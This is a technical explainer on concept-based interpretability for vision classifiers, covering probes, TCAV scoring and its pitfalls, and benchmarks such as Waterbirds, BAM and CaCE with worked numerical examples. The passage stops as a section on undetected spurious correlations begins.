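# Comparing which human concepts vision models rely on: concept activation vectors and concept discovery

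## Vision models, human concepts and three senses of reliance

A vision model takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns an output such as the name of the object in the picture. Most current vision models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set during training. Nobody can tell from the weights which properties of an image decide the result. Concept-based interpretability is research that tries to describe those properties in human terms. A researcher chooses a concept, such as stripes, water or a ruler beside a skin lesion, or lets an algorithm propose one, and then measures what part it plays inside the model.

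Researchers can use the same measurements to compare models. Two bird classifiers may be equally accurate even though one relies on the bird and the other on the water behind it. But "the model relies on water" has at least three meanings, and it can be true of a model in one sense but not another.

### From pixels to a class score

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one image is the layer's activation for that image. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

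It often helps to divide the network into an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into class scores. The head may be a single layer of weighted sums, so a feature can be present in the encoder's output but barely affect the scores because its weight is small.

The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the logit would rise if each number in the activation rose slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to update them, whereas concept methods keep the weights fixed and use gradients with respect to the activations.

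Most vision models are convolutional networks or vision transformers (ViTs). A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and needs a complete rectangle of pixels. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, is a widely used example. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, or token, and combines information across tokens through an operation called attention. It can run with some of the tokens missing.

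### Three kinds of training

A vision model's design and its training are separate choices. The standard supervised model is a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. People supplied the class labels, and training raises the logit of the correct class.

DINO, which Facebook's AI researchers released in 2021, is a self-supervised model trained on images alone. Two copies of a network receive different crops of the same photograph, and training pushes one copy (the student) to match the output of the other (the teacher), whose weights are a running average of the student's. The resulting encoder does not produce class logits.

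CLIP, released by OpenAI in the same year, is language-supervised, having learned from about 400 million images paired with text from the internet. An image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs into a shared space, and training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, a user encodes the class names as text and picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's, so the text vectors act as the classification head.

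Training on captions and training on labels may favour different evidence. The caption "ducks on a lake" rewards an encoder for representing the lake as well as the ducks, while the label "duck" rewards it for representing whatever separates ducks from the other classes. Accuracy alone cannot show whether this hypothesis about the models is correct.

### Equal accuracy, different evidence

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduces Waterbirds, a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. Each image shows a bird cut from a photograph and pasted onto a background of water or forest. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of waterbirds appear against water and about 95% of landbirds against forest. Only 56 images show a waterbird against forest.

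Sagawa and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 classifiers in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the error on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background currently has the highest error. With standard settings, average test accuracy was 97.3% for ordinary training and 97.4% for group DRO, but accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0% and 76.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, ordinary training averaged 93.8% but scored 6.7% on the worst combination, while group DRO averaged 93.2% and scored 86.0%.

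Average accuracy could hardly have revealed this, because it weights each group by its share of the training set. The two mismatched groups together count for about 5%, so a classifier that used only the background would still score about 95%.

Accuracy by group reveals the difference only because the researchers knew which attribute to group by and had labels for it. It also doesn't show which feature of the background matters, which could be the colour, the texture of waves or perhaps the horizon. Concept methods address finer questions like this.

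### Specifying a concept and reading it with a probe

A network has no entry marked "water", so a researcher has to specify the concept, and there are four usual ways to do it.

- Example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced concept activation vectors, defined some concepts with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.
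- Labels. A dataset may already record whether each image contains the concept, as Waterbirds does for backgrounds.
- Text. In a model such as CLIP the phrase "a photo of water" has a vector in the same space as the images.
- Discovery. An algorithm looks for recurring groups of image patches, or recurring directions in the activations, and a person names them afterwards if they can.

Specifying a concept with examples, labels or text requires someone to think of it in advance. Discovery can find a cue that nobody suspected, but it may also return things that have no name.

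The simplest tool for studying a specified concept is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while keeping the network fixed. For an activation a, it computes w · a + b, where w has one weight for each number in a and b is a constant, and it classifies the activation as "water" if the result is positive. The images used to train and test the probe, some with the concept and some without, form the probe dataset. Kim and colleagues obtain a concept activation vector (CAV) in the same way. They train a linear classifier to separate concept images from random ones and keep the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

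A probe's result depends on both the network and the probe dataset. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a skin-lesion classifier whose training images had never included an artificial microscope overlay. They added the overlay to the probe images and gradually raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the classifier stayed the same, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the overlay in the network's last two layers rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and classes.

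Probes can also succeed by memorising. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that language model researchers use to check for this, in which they give words random labels and see how well the probe learns them. A probe that works on one kind of image may also not transfer to another. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), almost all vision models encode "three", but many learn it separately for each regime of the data.

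### Encoding, sensitivity and dependence

Here, a denotes the activation that some layer produces for image x, and h(a) denotes the logit that the rest of the network computes from a for one class. Reliance on a concept C can mean any of the following.

A model encodes a concept C if a linear probe can predict from the activations a whether C is present, beating chance by a stated margin on images not used to train the probe.

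A model relies on a concept in the sense of sensitivity if the logit changes when the activation a moves along the concept's direction v, a vector of length one. The rate of change is the dot product of the gradient of h at a with v, ∇h(a) · v. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.1 along v raises the logit by about 0.04.

A model depends on a concept C if its prediction changes when someone removes C from the image x and leaves everything else unchanged. The measure is the difference in logit between x and the edited image, or the share of images whose predicted class changes.

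Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define these terms slightly differently. They say a representation encodes a quantity if it carries any statistical information about it, and the quantity is decodable if a given family of readouts can recover it. A layer that stores only the square of a number carries information about the number, but no readout can recover its sign. Their "decodability" is what this section calls encoding. Their "use" is close to dependence. A classifier uses a quantity if setting the quantity to one value rather than another changes the classifier's output distribution. They also point out that a probe can fail because the layer lacks the signal, because the probe is too weak to find it, or because there are too few images for the effect to show.

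#### Readable but unused

Su and Zhang prove that a concept can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. In their example, the activation consists of two independent numbers, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can decode M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output.

Trained networks come close to this. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) stacked two pictures in one image, a handwritten 0 or 1 above a coat or a dress, and trained a small ResNet on data in which the digit always agreed with the garment. The network's accuracy was 0% on the worst group of test images, in which the digit and garment disagreed. A linear probe on its final convolutional features still recovered the garment with high accuracy, but it did not do so for cars and trucks,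 which are harder to distinguish. The 0% score means that the garment never outweighed the digit, but does not quite prove that the garment's weight was zero.

Waterbirds is a milder case. A ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on the usual 95% mixture scored 73.8% on the worst group, and 93.7% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. So this network uses the bird, but the background can outweigh it. Consistent with this, they found that the logits for a whole image are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird and for the background.

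The same holds across models. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary training and group DRO produced classifiers with very different worst-group accuracy, but that the two performed similarly once only their last layers were retrained. Their encoders carried much the same information about the relevant object, so comparing them with linear probes would have missed most of the difference between the classifiers.

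#### A direction that no natural image follows

Sensitivity describes how a model's output would change if an activation moved a small step, and that step may lead to an activation that no photograph produces. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with loans. A classifier weights an applicant's gender by 0.9 and income by 0.1. A third input, taxes paid, always equals 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. A bank can therefore add a thousand times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. But the gradient with respect to gender, income and taxes changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible beside the financial inputs.

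Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data but has almost any chosen gradients. They manipulated their models deliberately and studied gradients at the input. But the manipulation works because training fixes a model's behaviour only along the surface where the data lie, and the argument also applies to a hidden layer if natural images fill only a thin part of its activation space.

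A CAV can have this problem without any manipulation. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first goes up when water is present but has no effect on the rest of the network. The second would change the logit but is nearly constant across natural images. The diagonal direction between them separates water from land, and a step along it also raises the logit. Encoding and sensitivity are both positive, even though the presence of water in a real image doesn't change the logit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses such combinations of a "disconnected" and a "dormant" direction in language models, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports comparable effects in unmodified models on natural tasks. How often an ordinary CAV in a vision model has this defect is a separate empirical question.

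A CAV from a linear classifier is a direction for reading a concept out of an activation. It may differ from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept appears. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore assigns each concept in a vision network two directions, one for reading and one for writing, and treats the writing direction as the right one to perturb along.

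#### An edit that makes a strange image

Removing water from a photograph means putting something else in its place, so testing for dependence is less direct than it sounds. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 then classified it as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares. It was wrong whether the missing patches were the most important ones, the least important ones or a random selection, because the black squares themselves affected the prediction. When Jain and colleagues instead dropped the tokens for the missing patches from a vision transformer, its prediction stayed the same or changed to a related class, sea slug.

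This makes it harder to compare models. If masking the water changes a ResNet's answer but not a transformer's, the two may differ in their use of water or only in their tolerance of black patches. Retraining the ResNet on partly masked images reduced the problem, but the retrained network is no longer quite the model under study. Even a plain black area can carry meaning. Kirichenko and colleagues note that an empty top half in their stacked images may suggest the digit 1, which has fewer white pixels than 0.

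### Which method measures which sense

The methods differ in what the researcher alters.

| Sense | What the researcher alters | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Nothing; the activations stay as they are | Linear probes; the accuracy of the classifier behind a CAV; the concepts that discovery methods extract, before any importance score |
| Sensitivity | The activation | TCAV, which counts how many images of a class have positive sensitivity; the importance scores of the discovery methods ACE and CRAFT |
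| Dependence | The image | Masking or replacing objects; swapping backgrounds; accuracy by group, where the groups differ only in the concept |

A claim that model A relies on water more than model B is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the sense of reliance. Ordinary and group-DRO training on Waterbirds can produce encoders in which the bird is about equally readable, but classifiers that depend on the background to very different degrees. Saying that the two models use the same evidence would then be nearly right about encoding and wrong about dependence. For some pairs of models, one of the comparisons is not yet defined. A researcher can probe both DINO and a supervised ResNet for water, but DINO has no class logit whose sensitivity to water can be measured until someone attaches a head, and the result will then depend partly on how the head was trained.

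## How TCAV scores a class's sensitivity to a concept

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures a classifier's reliance on a concept as sensitivity to that concept. It takes a trained classifier, one of its classes, one of its layers and example images of the concept, and produces a score between 0 and 1. For the class "zebra" and the concept "striped", the score is the share of zebra photographs for which moving the layer's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. Kim and colleagues designed the procedure for networks that are already trained, so it needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's training labels.

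### From example images to a score

The procedure has six steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activation of each image at one layer. A convolutional layer produces a block of numbers (width × height × channels), which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long vector.
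3. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept activations from the random ones.
4. Take the normal of the classifier's boundary, the vector perpendicular to it, on the side of the concept images, and scale it to length one. This is the CAV, v.
5. For each image of the class, compute how fast the class logit changes as the activation moves along v.
6. Report the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive.

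The separation in the third step is rarely perfect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that the classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy. Some researchers fit the direction with a support vector machine, which places the boundary according to the examples closest to it. Others subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation.

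To check that a CAV points at the intended concept, Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits.

The fifth step is the directional derivative from the previous section, the rate at which the logit h(a) changes as the activation a of image x moves along v. Written out as a limit, this conceptual sensitivity is

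S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

If X is the set of all images labelled with the class, the score is

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. Kim and colleagues repeat the whole calculation with fresh random images and discard any concept whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The striped images have an average activation of (5, 4) and the random images (1, 1), and both groups are spread equally in every direction. The best linear boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the averages. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the CAV is v = (0.8, 0.6).

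The zebra class has five photographs. The layers above this one are nonlinear, so the gradient of the zebra logit differs between photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 2.4 + 0 = 2.4 | yes |

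Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A tiny step along v would raise the zebra logit for four photographs and lower it for one. The score doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the logit, or that 80% of the zebras would lose their classification without stripes.

### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions. Photographs of stripes, dots and mesh all have a stronger repeated texture than random photographs, so a CAV for any of them partly represents texture in general. If the zebra logit rises with texture, "dotted" may score as high as "striped".

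Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, which replace the random images with images of alternative concepts. For stripes, the classifier separates striped images from a pool of dotted and meshed ones, so the CAV leaves out what the three textures share. In one hypothetical layer, the first neuron responds to any texture, and the second is positive for stripes and negative for dots. The average activations are (0, 0) for random images, (4, 1) for stripes and (4, −1) for dots, and the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 1) for every zebra. The ordinary CAVs point along (4, 1) and (4, −1), and both give positive derivatives, so both concepts score 1. The relative CAV for stripes against dots is (0, 1) and still scores 1, while the relative CAV for dots against stripes is (0, −1) and scores 0.

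A relative score can only rank the concepts in the comparison. With two concepts, the relative CAVs are opposites, so their scores add up to 1 unless some derivatives are zero. One concept will then score higher (or both will score 0.5) even if the class is barely sensitive to either. If the relative score for stripes is high in two networks, both are more sensitive to stripes than to the chosen alternatives, but they may differ greatly in how much they rely on texture.

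### The sign without the size

Kim and colleagues note that their score depends only on the sign of each derivative and that one could use a measure that also includes its size. In the worked example, if photograph 4 had a derivative of −20 instead of −0.2, the score would still be 0.8, but the average derivative would fall from 1.0 to about −3. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses such an average, the "magnitude TCAV score", taken over the images that the network assigns to the class.

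A TCAV score measures how common a concept's positive effect is across a class's images, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how strong the effect is. Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), describe a low score as a strong negative effect. But a score of 0 could equally come from a negative effect that is tiny in every image. It could even come from no effect at all, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV* (2026), because a derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive. A score of 0.5 may mean that the concept does almost nothing, or that it pushes half of the images strongly one way and half strongly the other.

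Counting signs also makes the score jump when a derivative crosses zero. Suppose a new batch of random images rotates the CAV in the worked example by 16 degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8). The derivative for photograph 2 changes from 0.2 to −0.2, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with an S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution, so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. With the standard normal version of that curve, the score would drop only from 0.73 to 0.70.

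Their smooth score is better read as a measure of how certain an effect's sign is, and it doesn't measure the effect's strength either. To score a whole class, they divide each derivative by the standard deviation it would have if the CAV were refitted many times on new samples. Doubling every logit, for example by doubling the weights of the network's last layer, doubles both the derivative and its standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same.

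### When the head is linear

Ignoring the derivative's size matters most at the end of a network. Suppose the rest of the network is linear in the layer's activations, so that the logit is h(a) = w · a + b. The gradient is then w for every image, and the derivative is always w · v. The score from a single CAV is therefore 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise, whatever images the class contains. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *E-TCAV* and use it to save computation, replacing a gradient for every image with one dot product.

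TCAV scores can hide large differences between models because they measure how often the derivative along the concept direction is positive, not how large it is. Take two classifiers with the same encoder and the concept direction v = (0, 1). The linear head's weights for the class are (2, 0.1) in model A and (2, 3) in model B, so the derivatives along v are 0.1 and 3 for every input. Model B is thirty times as sensitive to the concept, but both models have a TCAV score of 1.

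This situation is common because ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks all end by averaging each channel over the image and applying one linear layer, and researchers often attach a linear head to an encoder that has none. Aslam and colleagues trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception V3 to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where over 99% of blond people wear no necktie. They scored the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond". After the averaging step, all three networks scored exactly 1.000, with no variation over 30 CAVs, so the scores show the same direction of effect in each network but cannot be used to rank them.

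Averaging over many CAVs can hide the problem. At the last convolutional block of Inception V3, Aslam and colleagues report an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507 for CAVs fitted with support vector machines. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen scores of 0 would give exactly these figures. Scores of only 0 or 1 are expected here because only the averaging and the linear head follow that block. The average therefore means that about half of the CAVs fell on the positive side of the head's weights, not that about half of the images respond positively to neckties.

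*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in classifiers of skin lesions. At the last layers of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, every TCAV run returned a score of exactly 0 or 1. With the default settings of Captum, a widely used library, 95.8% of all scores were 0 or 1.

They also ranked seven dermatological concepts by score in each classifier and correlated the rankings between classifiers. With their version of TCAV, which used a middle layer as well as a late one, the average correlation was 0.07 between different classifiers and 0.32 between networks of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. When they instead edited the concepts in the images and recorded the change in the logit, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.88. The two methods may disagree because editing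 measures dependence rather than sensitivity. But networks that differ only in their seed respond similarly to edits, so much of the disagreement under TCAV probably comes from the scoring.

The TCAV score is also ambiguous because it uses a single logit, while the formula that turns logits into probabilities depends only on the differences between them. Adding (0, −1) to the head weights of every class in model A leaves all of its probabilities unchanged. But the weights for the class under study become (2, −0.9), and its TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and have opposite scores. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the difference between two logits, such as zebra minus horse, or for a yes-or-no classifier with only one logit.

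### Why raw derivatives are not comparable either

Reporting the derivatives themselves instead would make the scores depend on the scale of each network's activations. Suppose model C is a copy of model B whose encoder multiplies every activation by ten and whose head weights are ten times smaller, (0.2, 0.3). The two models compute the same logits for every image. But a step of length one is ten times smaller relative to model C's activations, so its derivative is 0.3 instead of 3.

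One correction is to measure steps relative to the typical length of an activation. When Nicolson and colleagues perturb vision models, they scale each concept vector by a small constant times the average norm (length) of the layer's activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) applies the same scaling to networks that grade spoken English, to make magnitudes comparable across layers and models. However, its final measure is based on the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient, which the scaling doesn't change. The table gives each measure for the three models, assuming an average norm of 5 in models A and B and 50 in model C.

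| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head weights | (2, 0.1) | (2, 3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| TCAV score for v = (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Derivative × average norm | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Cosine of gradient and CAV | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Both corrected measures give models B and C the same score and model A a different one. The scaled derivative estimates how much the logit would change for a step of a given relative size, whereas the cosine measures how much of the model's total sensitivity at that layer lies along the concept's direction.

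Scaling by the norm also has a weakness. If an encoder adds 100 to its first neuron for every image and the head's constant term compensates, the logits don't change, but the average norm rises from 5 to more than 100, and the scaled derivative rises about twentyfold. Scaling by the average gap between concept images and random images along v would avoid this, because a constant shift cancels out of the gap, but the result would then depend more heavily on which images the researcher had collected.

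The scale of the logit also varies between models. Rahman and colleagues trained one classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it could learn nothing about melanoma, and measured its response to edited images. Its largest change in logit was only 0.023 times the typical value for the real melanoma classifiers. The ratio was this small partly because the classifier's logits hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.12 on real images against 2.1 to 3.4 for the others. When Rahman and colleagues divided each model's changes by the spread of its logits, the ratio rose to 0.47.

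TCAV scores avoid these unit problems because multiplying all activations or all logits by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of any directional derivative. This helps when comparing networks with different internal scales, but it also means the scores cannot show which network is more sensitive to the concept.

### The first side-by-side results

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two convolutional classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concepts included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which was a class label in either network. The example images came from existing datasets and a search engine. Many of the scores were relative.

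Some findings matched common sense: "red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others suggested associations in the training photographs. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association other researchers had noticed by looking at examples. For "dumbbell", "arms" was more important than the alternatives, even though each concept had only 30 pictures. Earlier researchers had generated images of what a network treats as a dumbbell and found that they included an arm.

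These results allow only a limited comparison of the two networks. Kim and colleagues showed scores for all the layers of GoogLeNet but only for the last three of Inception V3, and scores can change from layer to layer. In both networks, the last block feeds only into averaging and a linear head, so any score there between 0 and 1 must be an average over CAVs. The results support the claim that certain concepts raise the logits of certain classes in these networks. They don't show whether GoogLeNet relies on stripes more than Inception V3 does, and Kim and colleagues didn't claim that they do.

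Kim and colleagues also compared a network with a doctor. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, the concepts that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For level 1, a type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease also scored fairly high, and the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The sign of the sensitivity was enough to be useful here, because the question was whether the aneurysms should count towards level 1 at all. Kim and colleagues tested the scores more directly by training networks on photographs with captions written into them. They could estimate whether each network was using the image or the caption from its accuracy on caption-free images.

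## Tests of concept scores on models whose reliance is known

Researchers can check a concept score against a known answer by controlling what a network learns. They plant a cue, such as a caption or a pasted dog, in the training images, then edit test images to see how much the network uses it. The cue should score higher in a network that uses it more. The known answer is usually how much the network depends on the cue, while TCAV measures sensitivity, so these experiments also test how well sensitivity predicts dependence.

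### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

For their test with captions, Kim and colleagues used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into the image. The noise level p was the chance that a random word replaced the correct one. At p = 0, every captioned cab carried the word "cab", while at p = 0.3 each had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. When the captions were reliable, a network could learn to use the word, the object or both.

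Kim and colleagues used each network's accuracy on images without captions as an approximate ground truth and compared it with the network's TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept. They defined the image concept with photographs of the class and the caption concept with captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

Judging by accuracy, all four networks used the object more than the caption for cabs, and the image concept scored high in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the image concept's score both rose with the noise level. The cucumber result is more useful for comparing models because the networks differed in how much they relied on the object, and the scores varied accordingly.

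However, accuracy on images without captions only shows whether a network can recognise the object alone. A network could recognise every uncaptioned cab and still misclassify a cab captioned "cucumber". *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a stricter check, with the same three classes but letter tags instead of words. Each network classifies 200 images per class in which the tag indicates a different class from the object. The paper's attribution scores, which estimate how much a concept contributes to the output, broadly followed the networks' accuracy on these images.

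Kim and colleagues also asked 50 online workers to rate how important the image and the caption were to the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The workers' ratings identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the study shows a weakness of saliency maps but doesn't show that people interpret TCAV scores correctly.

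### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a larger test called BAM. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each pairing of 10 object classes with 10 scene classes. Every image has both an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train either an object classifier or a scene classifier.

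Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed either the object or the scene from the test images.

| Test images | Accuracy of object model | Accuracy of scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene with the object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Chance is 10%, so each model fails completely without its own kind of evidence and does slightly better without the other kind.

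The model contrast score measures whether an explanation method detects this difference. Let G(f) be the importance, between 0 and 1, that the method assigns to a concept in model f. If model f₁ relies on the concept more than model f₂, then

model contrast score = G(f₁) − G(f₂)

G is the TCAV score for TCAV and the average importance of the object's pixels for a saliency method. Yang and Kim use a difference because a method that always returned zero would otherwise seem to do well on any concept that a model ignores. TCAV had the highest contrast between the object model and the scene model. GradCAM, which builds a coarse saliency map from the last convolutional layer, was a close second.

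This was an easy case because one model relies entirely on objects and the other hardly at all. Yang and Kim therefore also trained ten scene classifiers, varying how useful a dog was for identifying the scene. Every training image of a bamboo forest contained a dog. Dogs appeared in no other scene class for the first classifier, in two others for the third, and in all ten classes for the tenth. The more classes contain dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

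| Share of scene classes with a dog | With dog | Without dog | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 20% | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 30% | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| 40% | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 50% | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 60% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 70% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 80% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 100% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

Yang and Kim computed each classifier's contrast with the last one and correlated it with the drop in accuracy. TCAV had the highest correlation, again closely followed by GradCAM. The other methods' contrasts changed much less across the series.

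Six of the classifiers, however, lose 14 to 21 points, and the other four lose almost nothing. A score that fell in ten equal steps would correlate with these drops at about 0.87, even though it would miss the jump between 60% and 70%. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that TCAV separates classifiers that use the dog from those that don't, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the six that do.

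The design also removed most of the obstacles to comparing scores between models. All the networks were ResNet-50s that Yang and Kim fine-tuned from the same ImageNet checkpoint on images from the same two collections. They computed the dog CAV from 100 benchmark images with a pasted dog and 100 benchmark scenes without objects, so the concept images closely resembled the test images. Each final score averaged the scores of the layers that passed a significance test, which reduces the influence of any one layer, although the layers that pass may differ between networks.

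BAM is therefore evidence that a large gap in TCAV scores probably reflects a real gap in reliance, but only for networks that share an architecture and a starting point, and only when the concept images come from the same distribution as the task. At least one of these conditions fails when comparing a ResNet with a vision transformer, or a network trained on labels with one trained on captions. TCAV's rankings agreed poorly across Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers, which suggests that these conditions matter.

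### When the score follows the training data

BAM establishes which model relies on a concept more, but not by how much the concept changes the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured that amount directly. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C, they define the effect as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

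where E is an average over images and "do" means that the researcher adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. If the average probability of "bathroom" is 0.7 with a pasted object and 0.4 without it, the effect is 0.3. This is a measure of dependence.

In the simplest test, small networks classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour. The first network was trained on equal numbers of red and green bars in each class. The second was trained on data in which 90% of horizontal bars but only 10% of vertical bars were red, and the third on a 60/40 mixture. Colour had no effect on the classifications of any of the three networks, but their TCAV scores were 0, 1.0 and 0.76, respectively.

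TCAV can even rank such networks in the wrong order. The network trained with 98% of horizontal bars and 2% of vertical bars in red did use colour, with an effect of 0.47, and its TCAV score was 0.96. The network trained on the 90/10 mixture did not use colour, yet it scored higher. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class in the training data distorts TCAV scores. Counting only the signs of the derivatives may also contribute, because a dependence on colour too weak to change any prediction can still make every derivative positive.

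TCAV did better on images made the same way as BAM's. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s to distinguish bathrooms from showers and varied how often a pasted object appeared in each class. The table also includes a simple association, the difference in the classifier's average output between images that happen to contain the object and images that don't.

| Bathrooms / showers with the object | True effect | Simple association | TCAV score |
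|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.490 | 0.944 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

TCAV ranks the four networks correctly, but the gaps between its scores don't match the differences in true effect. Between the second and fourth rows, the true effect more than doubles while the score rises by only 0.056. The simple association also ranks the networks correctly, and its values are closer to the true effects even though it doesn't use the network's internals. Ranking these networks is not a demanding test, because reliance rose with the correlation in the training data. In the bar experiment, reliance did not track the correlation, and TCAV scores followed the correlation.

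TCAV scores are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Suppose one network was trained on images of ducks mostly on water and another on images of ducks in varied places. If the first network has a higher TCAV score for water, it may rely on water more, or the score may only reflect that water and ducks appeared together more often in its training set.

### Shortcuts that nobody tests for

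In the tests described so far, the researcher knew which concept to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the researcher does not know. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

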